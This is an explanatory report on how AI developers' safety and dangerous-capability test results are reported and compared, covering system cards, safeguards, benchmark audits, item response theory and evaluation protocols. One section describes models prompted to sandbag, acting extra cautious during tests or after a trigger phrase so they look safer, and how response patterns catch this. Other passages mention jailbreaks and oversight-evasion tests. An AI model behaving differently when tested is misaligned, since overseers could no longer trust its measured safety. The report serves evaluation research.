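At least one report partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but no single test met nearly that many. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long biorisk questions. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

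All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory problems. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it. The three versions and the details reported with them differed:

| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model had to choose | One correct answer | All correct answers | One correct answer |
| Human expert score reported | Yes | Yes | No |
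| Labelled confidence interval | No | No | Yes |

Choosing every correct answer is much harder than choosing one, so the scores for o3 and Opus 4 can't be compared directly. The format can also hide progress within one company. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, but when SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. However, 59% would be a low ceiling, and OpenAI had also used an early version of the question set, so the format may not fully explain the different results. Still, anyone relying on OpenAI's report would have missed what looks like a real gain in a dangerous ability.

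Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models and found that it did somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts to Google's six results. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, which is much more worrying than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini. However, the virology experts had taken a harder format of the test than Gemini did, so at least one of the six comparisons makes Gemini look better against the experts than it should.

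Anthropic's report describes a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but gives no example, so we can't tell whether they test recall of facts or the ability to plan. With so few questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion about risk. The missing detail on elicitation hinders comparisons most, because prompts, tools and budgets can change a score so much. To compare developers' conclusions, readers also need to know which results would have changed them, because two developers may both call a model acceptable even though one might have said so at almost any score.

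These reports were among the most detailed of their time. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) shows that coverage varied widely between developers. One developer ran five tests of a model's ability to get around oversight and seven of its ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. Another relied entirely on outside tests by Apollo Research, and others had no such tests. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time, but they studied only three reports, all from spring 2025.

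With better reporting, readers would have known that o3 and Opus 4 were given different versions of the virology test, but the scores still would not have been comparable. The scores for o3 and o1 became comparable only through SecureBio's rerun.

### Results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a post from FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish safety test results from both before and after they add safeguards.

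The post covers models that are now old. OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had published results only for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and had not clearly defined the term. Google had published results only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place. Comparing the Claude and Gemini figures would therefore have meant comparing what Claude was able to do with what Gemini did when it could still refuse.

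To show why both are needed, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry questions related to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be attacker might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the original questions correctly.

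GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only their ability is compared. o1 looks similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro on compliance alone, although it would be more useful to someone who got past its refusals. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used harmless questions as a stand-in for a proper test of ability. They acknowledge that their thresholds for calling a model risky were arbitrary.

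### System cards in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, the practice of testing with and without safeguards had spread, but developers still differed in which results they put first.

On 1 September, Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved users who need fewer restrictions on biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic says in the system card that it tested Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public gets, and that it notes which one it used. This is clearly better than reporting results for an undefined "low-refusal" version. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and no safeguards in another, so refusals may still have lowered some capability scores.

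Anthropic also has a helpful-only version, which it tested on running online influence campaigns. That version scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed so easy that it would not separate strong models, and because the people being influenced were simulated. A result for Fable 5.1 would measure something different.

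The headline scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were measured with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. Google apparently did the opposite for Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for cyber defence. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, says that Google measured its public scores, including 88.2% on a test called SEC-bench Pro, without guardrails.

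Tests of a single model can also produce opposite results within weeks. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several variants of OpenAI's model, including requests for help evading biological screening. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request, even with the filters off. Variants with the full production safeguards also refused every time. The description "GPT-6.2 Astra without filters" is therefore too imprecise for a comparison, because it fits both the early variant and the updated one.

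| Results published in autumn 2026 | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, tests of underlying ability | Relaxed or absent |
| Claude Fable 5.2, headline scores | On, unless noted |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, public cyber scores | Off, according to The Culled Criterion |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI's cyber tests | Off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's biology tests | Several settings, from none to full |

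Even a model's name can be misleading. In Google DeepMind's 2025 model card *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google explained that it had renamed the version it previously called by that name and now used the name for a later version. In June 2026, two days after releasing the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had said "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one test. Anthropic listed these small mistakes openly, but anyone who had already copied the figures into a comparison would have had the wrong model or setting.

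Two of these developers' tests overlap most clearly in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports results for Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, where GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, and on ExploitGym, where Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives GPT-6 Astra 42.4%. But the developers may have set up tests of the same name differently, and even a stronger model could only tie GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench.

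Anthropic says it generally took figures for other developers' models from those developers' reports or from public leaderboards, although it ran some tests itself. A row in one of its tables may therefore contain results from several companies' test set-ups. Comparisons between Anthropic's own models are more reliable, provided it retested the older models under the same conditions.

Other developers also publish results that are easier to compare between their own models than with another company's. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reuses the refusal test that xAI introduced with Grok 4. This helps readers follow xAI's models over time, but the test covers crimes that xAI's own policy prohibits, so another company's refusal rate may be based on different requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour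 as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Because the tasks come from real work at OpenAI, the comparison is more relevant to how the company uses its models, but outsiders can't run the same test on Claude or Gemini.

Developers' conclusions are no easier to compare than their scores, because "below the threshold" in one company's report need not mean the same as in another's. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached its "CB-1" level, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It fell short of "CB-2", which requires a model to replace rare expert talent. OpenAI assesses biological abilities against levels called High and Critical, as in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Google has its own Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* bases its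 assessment on scenarios in which a model could add to severe harm, and describes its estimates of that harm as highly uncertain.

Some recent reports separate results that readers need to keep apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats fixed jailbreaks separately from jailbreaks spread over several messages, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses elicitation separately for cybersecurity and for manipulation. Other reports leave readers to gather information from more than one document. Readers of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, for example, have to consult the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for more on the model's limitations.

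### An audit of 102,000 results

Besides system cards, the public record includes leaderboards and results from outside testers. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked what information came with each result.

The audit first had to establish what each score referred to. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH referred to its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as published by Artificial Analysis. Each of the audit's 50,461 entries is therefore a combination of a model, a benchmark and a specific measure.

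The finding that 96.5% of entries lacked a basic setting is based on a short list of settings. For ordinary benchmarks, the list contains only the temperature and the limit on output length. For tests of AI agents, it also includes the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and the last two were missing from every entry. The limits on the run can determine the result of a hacking test. An entry that reported every setting on the list could still be impossible to reproduce exactly, because the list doesn't include the hardware or the random seed.

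On 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. The zero may partly reflect the audit's use of structured records, which could easily omit a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card. But a reader comparing thousands of scores has the same difficulty, since somebody has to find each setting and copy it out.

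Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, so nobody could check most scores against a second report. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). Reuel and colleagues give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all pairs with more than one reporter. This is probably because many of those pairs have no shared measure to compare.

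The 181 groups are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the record, so the 51.9% can't be applied to all published scores. The threshold is also the same for every benchmark, however noisy, so a gap above it doesn't necessarily mean that a score is wrong. In an extreme case, where a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two identical runs will differ by more than five percentage points about 44% of the time. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably chance and some comes from different set-ups, but the two are hard to separate without the settings.

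Developers were the sole source for just 0.8% of safety benchmark results, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents and 12.5% for general benchmarks. Results from outsiders are independent, but there is usually no second result to confirm them. The audit covers benchmarks with results in public collections, so it is likely to miss private tests, such as Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions, which outsiders are least able to check.

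### Why developers change or withhold their methods

Some changes come from the rush before a release. A team might plan ten trials, lose three to a computing fault and report only five because everyone else is ready to launch. Outside testers work to the same timetable. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent its first findings four days later. It received updated variants on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, so it had a week to repeat any tests that the update had affected. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

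Developers sometimes release a model before its report. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite its promises to publish safety information. A spokesperson had said a week earlier that the card was "forthcoming". The report that Reed and colleagues examined is from 27 June.

Other changes improve the test. SecureBio recommended the harder virology format after OpenAI had published its o3 results, and the harder format showed a difference that the easier one had not. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after concluding that it no longer measured software ability meaningfully. Replacing a bad test is better than keeping it for the sake of a consistent series, especially as developers can rerun older models on the new test.

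Developers also have reasons to keep details private. Reed and colleagues suggest three: a test question might reveal something useful to an attacker, a published question might end up in the training data of later models, and elicitation methods might be commercially valuable or help people misuse the model. Reed and colleagues don't know which explains any particular omission.

Most of these concerns don't justify withholding every detail. A developer can remove the name of a pathogen from a sample question and still show what kind of knowledge it tests. Publishing one example out of 33 carries far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set. Developers could also report the number of questions, the answer format, the number of runs and the safeguards in place. These details reveal little to an attacker and would settle many of the doubts about the results above.

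Elicitation methods are harder to compare, because the useful details may be the ones a developer wants to protect. Reed and colleagues propose that developers share the full method with an independent third party, who can then state publicly whether it followed good practice. This could reassure readers that a developer made a serious attempt to bring out its model's abilities. Readers still wouldn't know whether a competitor had tried as hard, unless the same third party had seen both methods.

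## Can statistics put differently tested models on one scale?

Exam boards have long had to compare students who took different exams. If this year's exam is harder than last year's, a score of 60% may reflect more knowledge than 65% did a year ago. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, accounts for this by estimating question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Researchers now apply it to AI models, treating the models as test-takers and the tasks or prompts as questions.

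A common version gives each model one number and each item two. The chance that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

Here t is the model's trait, the ability or tendency that the test measures, and b is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates models above its difficulty from models below it. When t equals b, the chance of passing is 50%. When t is one unit above b, the chance is 73% for an item with a = 1 and 95% for an item with a = 3. If a is close to zero, strong and weak models pass about equally often, so testers learn almost nothing from the item.

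In a safeguard test, "passing" can mean refusing a harmful request rather than solving a problem, and t then measures how readily a model refuses.

### Linking two tests through shared items

In this hypothetical example, model A takes 100 easy items, model B takes 100 hard ones, and both also take 30 shared items. The table shows how many each model passes.

| | Easy items (100) | Shared items (30) | Hard items (100) |
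|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 15 | not taken |
| Model B | not taken | 22 | 50 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every item has a = 1 and that all the items in a column are equally difficult. The scale has no natural zero, so we can set the difficulty of the shared items at 0. A passes half of them, which puts its trait at 0. B passes 22 and fails 8, which puts its trait at ln(22/8), or about 1.0. A's results on the easy items then put their difficulty at about −1.4, and B's results on the hard items put theirs at about 1.0.

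For the items each model didn't take, the formula predicts that A would pass about 27% of the hard ones and B about 92% of the easy ones. B is the stronger model, even though it scored 50% on its own items and A scored 80% on its own.

The comparison depends entirely on the 30 shared items. B's lead of 1.0 has a standard error of about 0.55, and giving A another thousand easy items wouldn't reduce that error, because A's own results are the only evidence of how hard those items are. Results from many other models that had taken all three sets would help. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models this way to link subsets of a benchmark that have no items in common. This is rarely practical with human test-takers, because few people can get through every question.

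Linking also requires a shared item to be equally hard for any two models with the same level of the trait, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Suppose 10 of the 30 shared items were in B's training data, and B passed all 10 from memory. On the other 20, A passes 10 and B passes 12, so B's true lead is about 0.4. The formula doesn't distinguish memory from ability, so the error would carry over to every item that only one model took.

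A model can also score well on some items because of a habit unrelated to the trait being measured. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning items. Items that the same models tended to pass often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", so part of a model's score came from its tendency to favour particular answers. A safety test in which the right response is nearly always a refusal has the same weakness.

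Testers can look for items that favour one model, but the check is partly circular because they have to compare models with the same level of the trait, and they estimate that level from the items themselves. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) describes this problem for safety prompts in several languages. The researchers had to choose "anchor" prompts, which work the same way in every language, before they had a common scale. They checked their selection method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts were sound. Linking the languages on one scale worked worst when all the unsound prompts were biased in the same direction, because their errors could not cancel out.

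In tests of AI agents, what counts as an item may be unclear. When another model improvises the environment, as in AISI's simulated hacking challenges, two models that start from the same scenario soon face different situations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, lists how to define an item in such tests as an open problem.

### Eight safety benchmarks, 192 models

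The largest study of this kind on safety tests is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), a project by AISI staff and independent researchers. The study collected responses from 192 models to 5,255 items in eight benchmarks. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model gave one response per item, at zero temperature and with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and each benchmark's usual judge scored the responses.

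The researchers estimated every model's trait on each benchmark separately. They then looked for a smaller number of underlying factors that could explain why results on some benchmarks rise and fall together. For this they used the 134 models with a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors as follows:

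- **Refusal strictness.** Three benchmarks of harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) are at one end. At the other is OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- **Truthfulness.** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer define this factor, which has almost no correlation with refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm.** AdvBench and Health-ORSC define this one. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

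An average over these benchmarks would mix two opposite tendencies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A single benchmark can contain a similar mixture. Ai2, a research institute, found that harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark mainly reflect safety, while the harmless ones are more closely associated with general reasoning.

The third factor is the least certain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't settle whether there are two factors or three. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only benchmarks of the eight that use phrase lists as judges, and phrase lists performed badly in Nguyen and colleagues' study of jailbreaks. The two benchmarks' results may therefore be related partly because their judges make the same type of error.

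The study also tried to shorten the tests. An item that nearly every model passes reveals little about any of them. Under the formula above, an item provides a²P(1 − P) units of information. With a = 2, that is 1 unit for a model with a 50% chance of passing and 0.19 for a model with a 95% chance. An adaptive test picks the most informative item for the current estimate of the model's trait, updates the estimate after the response, and repeats.

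About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, with 18–34% less error than ten random items. That shortens those benchmarks by 97–99%. The advantage shrinks in longer tests, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive tests are useful for comparisons because two models can take different items and still get estimates on the same scale. However, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), which also applied adaptive tests to safety, reports substantial ceiling effects. When the safest models pass almost everything, few items can separate them.

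#### Catching models that behave differently in a test

Sandbagging usually means hiding an ability, but in this study it meant hiding a lack of caution. The researchers prompted models to be more careful than usual during HarmBench so that they would look safer. They checked whether each pattern of passes and failures was plausible for a model with that trait. A model that passes hard items and fails easy ones looks suspicious even if its total score is ordinary. They set the check to flag 10% of normal models by mistake.

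| When the model was extra careful | Flagged by its response pattern |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 90% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 97% |
| All the time | 35% |

A model that is careful throughout the test is hard to detect because it looks like a model that really is stricter. Comparing the test's estimate of its trait with an earlier one caught 84% of these cases, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of all three kinds. Each rate comes from only about 30 runs. A newly released model has no earlier estimate, and comparing it with its predecessor wouldn't help, because the new model may really have improved.

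The researchers also checked whether an online service was still running the model it named. They compared 500 responses from each of 16 services with stored responses and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. One service's TruthfulQA results differed from those two months earlier on 33.6% of items, while the researchers expected about 2%. TruthfulQA is a noisy way to detect a change, though, because the median service's results differed on 25% of items between repeated runs.

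All of this sandbagging came from prompts. A model that had learned to deceive testers might spread its extra caution more cleverly, and the study doesn't show that the checks would catch it.

The number of models is also small by the standards of human testing. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half, the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. A statistical correction that shrinks extreme estimates raised this to 68%. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and also found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

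### A benchmark's own questions and others like them

Even if two models answer the same benchmark questions, a difference between them can mean a difference in accuracy on those questions or on the whole population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

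For example, a tester asks a model 200 questions ten times each. The model gets half of them right every time and the other half wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 50%, with practically no uncertainty. But it might have scored higher or lower on another 200 questions from the same population, so its generalized accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Asking the same questions another hundred times wouldn't reduce that margin.

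Attackers won't limit themselves to the questions on a tester's list, so generalized accuracy is usually what matters for safety, but it is harder to establish. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the publication, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Testers can estimate both from averages, provided they calculate the uncertainty differently for each. For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to item response theory and treat question difficulties as random draws from a wider distribution. The software estimates how much difficulty varies and how able each model is, then uses these estimates to calculate the accuracy and its uncertainty. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, this method gave similar accuracies to plain averages but narrower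 margins of error.

The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions. Testers can check some of them against the data, but it is harder to check whether the questions resemble a random draw from the population of interest. An expert who writes 33 questions about bioweapons writes the ones that come to mind, and a mixed model provides little information about dangerous questions that nobody thought of.

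### Separating the model from its set-up

All 192 models in the August study ran with the same settings. The study therefore shows how to compare models that took different items, but not models that had different prompts, tools or budgets. To see why that is harder, we can write a score as a sum:

score = model effect + set-up effect + interaction

The set-up effect is how much a set-up raises or lowers scores in general. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model does in a given set-up than the other two terms predict.

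Suppose model A scores 70 in its developer's set-up and model B scores 60 in another developer's. Even if we ignore any interaction between model and set-up, many explanations fit these scores perfectly. A might be 10 points better, with the two set-ups equally good. The models might be equally good, with A's set-up adding 10 points more than B's. Or B might be 10 points better, with A's set-up adding 20 points more. Running more tasks would measure the two scores more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

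More sophisticated analysis doesn't help. A Bayesian method, which combines data with prior assumptions, will produce an estimate for each model, but here how much of the gap in scores it attributes to the models rather than the tests depends entirely on those assumptions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that priors can't replace the missing link between two separate groups of results.

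Crossed runs can provide that link. In the next table, two other models, C and D, have run in both set-ups.

| | Set-up 1 | Set-up 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | not run |
| Model B | not run | 60 |
| Model C | 50 | 42 |
| Model D | 40 | 32 |

C and D both score 8 points higher in set-up 1. If B also gained 8 points there, it would score 68, and A's lead would be 2 points instead of 10.

If C instead gained 14 points in set-up 1 and D gained only 2, the average gain would still be 8, but B would score 62 if it responded like D and 74 if it responded like C. A could then be 8 points ahead of B or 4 points behind. Running more models in both set-ups would show how much the gain varies, but B could still be unusual. To find out B's actual gain, testers have to run it in set-up 1. If they also run A in set-up 2, they may find that A wins in one set-up and B in the other, in which case neither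 is better in general.

(Real analyses usually add these effects on the log-odds scale, the one inside the formula for item response theory, because no set-up can add 8 points to a score of 97%.)

Hardy and colleagues measured how much this matters in tests of AI agents on tasks such as programming, web browsing and customer service. Their main data covered 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks, with some models run in more than one scaffold. They calculated each ranking's reliability, the share of the relevant variation in scores that comes from lasting differences rather than noise. A ranking unaffected by noise would have a reliability of 1.

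Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves. So a leaderboard can rank combinations reliably even when it is a poor guide to which model is best.

More tasks would barely help. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / n)

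where V is a variance and n is the number of scaffolds. If the interaction varies as much as the models do, reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two or 0.8 with four. In Hardy and colleagues' data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would have gone from 0.148 to 0.153.

Those estimates are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the other three had three. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings was 0.151, but anything from 0.004 to 0.577 was plausible. None of the nine was a safety test, but models also run in scaffolds during hacking tests, so those tests have the same problem.

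A recent hacking test shows how much the set-up can affect a model's result. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen, a consulting firm, told 18 models to break into a corporate network unaided, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. The firm then gave the model in 15th place an attack harness, and that model matched Claude Mythos. The other models would need to be tested with the same harness to show whether it helps them all as much or happened to suit this one.

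### One index from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines published benchmark scores into a single number for each model's general ability. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It uses the same formula as item response theory, but treats a whole benchmark as one item and predicts the model's score on it. Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so two models can get comparable numbers without having taken any of the same tests.

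The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *Methodology*. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks and uses scores from Epoch AI's own tests, outside leaderboards and developers' reports.

The formula has no term for the test set-up. Epoch AI tests models consistently in its own runs, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the outside scores generally come from different scaffolds. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example from different levels of reasoning effort, the index takes the highest, which favours models that people have tested in more ways.

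Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, while Epoch AI measured 55% and attributed the gap to evaluation settings. A rise from 55% to 65% corresponds to about 5 points on the index for a benchmark where scores climb slowly with ability, such as WeirdML, and about 2 points for one where they climb quickly, such as ARC-AGI. A model with that advantage on every benchmark would therefore gain 2 to 5 index points, and GPT-5 is only 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unrelated differences in set-up would partly cancel out over many benchmarks, but a developer's habit of testing its own models more generously would still raise their index scores. Epoch AI says that including its own tests and independent leaderboards reduces the effect of cherry-picked scores.

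The Cyber ECI, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, is the version closest to safety testing. Token budgets and scaffolds strongly affect scores on such tests, so unequal set-ups could distort the Cyber ECI more than the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also warns against using the Cyber ECI to judge whether cyber ability is growing faster than other abilities, because the method scales every domain to grow at the same overall pace.

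A similar index for safeguards would be harder to justify. One number works fairly well for general ability because models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on others. But a model that does better on one safety benchmark can do worse on another, as happens with HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard. Anyone combining them would have to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, which is a value judgement that test data can't settle.

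## What should a common protocol fix, and what should it leave open?

If testers run each model in a different set-up, no statistical method can separate a model's ability from the effect of its set-up. Testers who agree on a protocol in advance can avoid some of these differences and plan crossed runs for the rest, testing each model in each set-up. But a protocol that made every run identical would stop testers from adjusting the set-up to each model, which they often have to do to find out how dangerous the model is.

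In best-practice guidance published in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended that testers always score every model with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. A test of a model's capabilities may need prompts chosen to suit that model.

### Scoring and set-up for different decisions

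Models in a ranking need to be scored the same way, because otherwise a difference in their scores may only reflect a difference between judges. The Network also advises testers to check an automatic judge against human decisions on a representative sample of responses. That sample needs enough responses from every model, because even a shared judge's errors can differ between models.

The number of attempts is part of both set-up and scoring, because it affects what a model produces and how testers count the results. A protocol for ranking models has to fix this number, even if it lets the prompts vary.

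In tracking, a strict rule about scoring might seem to stop testers from ever replacing a poor judge. But they can repeat the scoring much more easily than the test. If they have kept a model's full responses, they can apply a better judge to them years later, even after the developer has withdrawn the model. To try a better prompt, they would need the old model back. So someone who wants a long series has more reason to freeze the prompts than the judge. (The exception is a test in which the model learns during the run whether its answers are right, because a different judge would have changed what the model did next.)

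When evaluators decide whether a single model crosses a threshold, common scoring matters less than whether the test set-up gives the model a proper chance to show what it can do. When a regulator applies the same threshold to several developers, common scoring becomes important, and so does how hard each developer tried to get its model to perform well.

The guidance is least helpful on how much effort to put into finding a good set-up. Two laboratories could follow it exactly, with the same purpose and scoring, and still get results that aren't comparable because one spent two days looking for good prompts and the other spent a month. A common protocol would need a more specific rule for choosing the set-up.

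### Five rules for choosing the set-up

The simplest rule gives every model the same prompt, tools and budget. It is cheap, outsiders can check that testers followed it, and no developer can gain an advantage by giving testers more help. Few rules work better for tracking. In a ranking, however, the choice of common set-up may determine which model wins, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed.

OpenAI suggests a variant in which testers choose a few standard harnesses before they start and use the same ones for every model. METR's time-horizon tests work roughly this way, with a small set of reusable scaffolds. If every model runs in every harness, no model gets more chances than another, and the results depend less on any single harness. This approach doesn't help if all the harnesses lack a feature that one developer's models rely on.

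Another rule is to spend the same effort searching for a good set-up for each model, and let the chosen set-ups differ. Testers might allow 20 prompts, three scaffolds and 40 hours of work per model, and choose the best set-up by the same method each time. Human effort is hard to equalise, but the Network notes that a language model can do some of the searching. Testers could then use the same automatic prompt-writer for every model, with the same number of rounds and the same budget. The prompt-writer might be better at writing for models from its own developer, so testers would need to try more than one prompt-writer. Equal effort can also leave one model much further from its best performance than another.

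Testers can also base the set-up on a particular attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes elicitation as sufficient when it matches what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. This gives the score a clear meaning, such as the chance that someone with a week and $1,000 succeeds. It can also rank models differently from a test that gives each model the same number of attempts. Suppose one attempt with model A costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, while one with model B costs $100 and succeeds 10% of the time. If attempts are independent, $1,000 buys an 87% chance of at least one success with A (100 attempts) and a 65% chance with B (ten attempts). A is therefore more useful to this attacker, even though B looks more dangerous per attempt. OpenAI recommends that testers consider reporting the expected cost of a success,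 which here is $500 for A and $1,000 for B.

A rule that testers must match the attacker works only if they state the attacker's resources in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, gives a score of 75% on this point to one policy that ties elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers, and notes that the developer could have said more about the resources it assumes. Without such figures, two developers can both claim to have matched the attacker after very different amounts of work. The attacker's methods also improve after a model's release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

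For a threshold decision, the natural rule is to test each model with the best set-up anyone can find, since a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous ability shouldn't stop at a prompt they know is mediocre. But nobody can be sure of having found the best set-up, so a comparison of two such results is partly a comparison of how well the testers searched. OpenAI advises testers to label such a comparison as one made under different optimised set-ups. It also says that a custom harness for every task and model would be ideal for drawing out ability but is currently impractical.

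The last option is to run each model twice, once in a standard set-up and once in a tailored one, and publish both scores, as ARC Prize does for its games. OpenAI already asks outside testers who measure its models' abilities to include at least a baseline run in Codex. It also proposes the open-source version of Codex as a possible fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. Other developers might object, since OpenAI's models could have an advantage in the company's own harness. An industry-wide standard run would probably need a neutral harness, or several developers' harnesses with every model run in each.

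Doing both a standard run and a tailored run seems the best default for tests of dangerous abilities. The standard run provides a stable series for tracking results over time, and the tailored run provides better evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold. However, two runs cost more than one, and companies will be tempted to advertise whichever score suits them. The protocol can limit the tailored run to a stated attacker budget so that testers know when to stop.

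### Keeping a tailored test honest

A tailored run gives testers many opportunities to fool themselves, mainly by adjusting the set-up to the questions on which they will report results. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It advises testers to split the items into three groups with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of about two to five items, on which they can try things out by hand and read the responses.
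- A tuning set, usually 70–80% of the items, on which they compare prompts and settings.
- A final set, usually 20–30%, which they don't look at until they have finished tuning.

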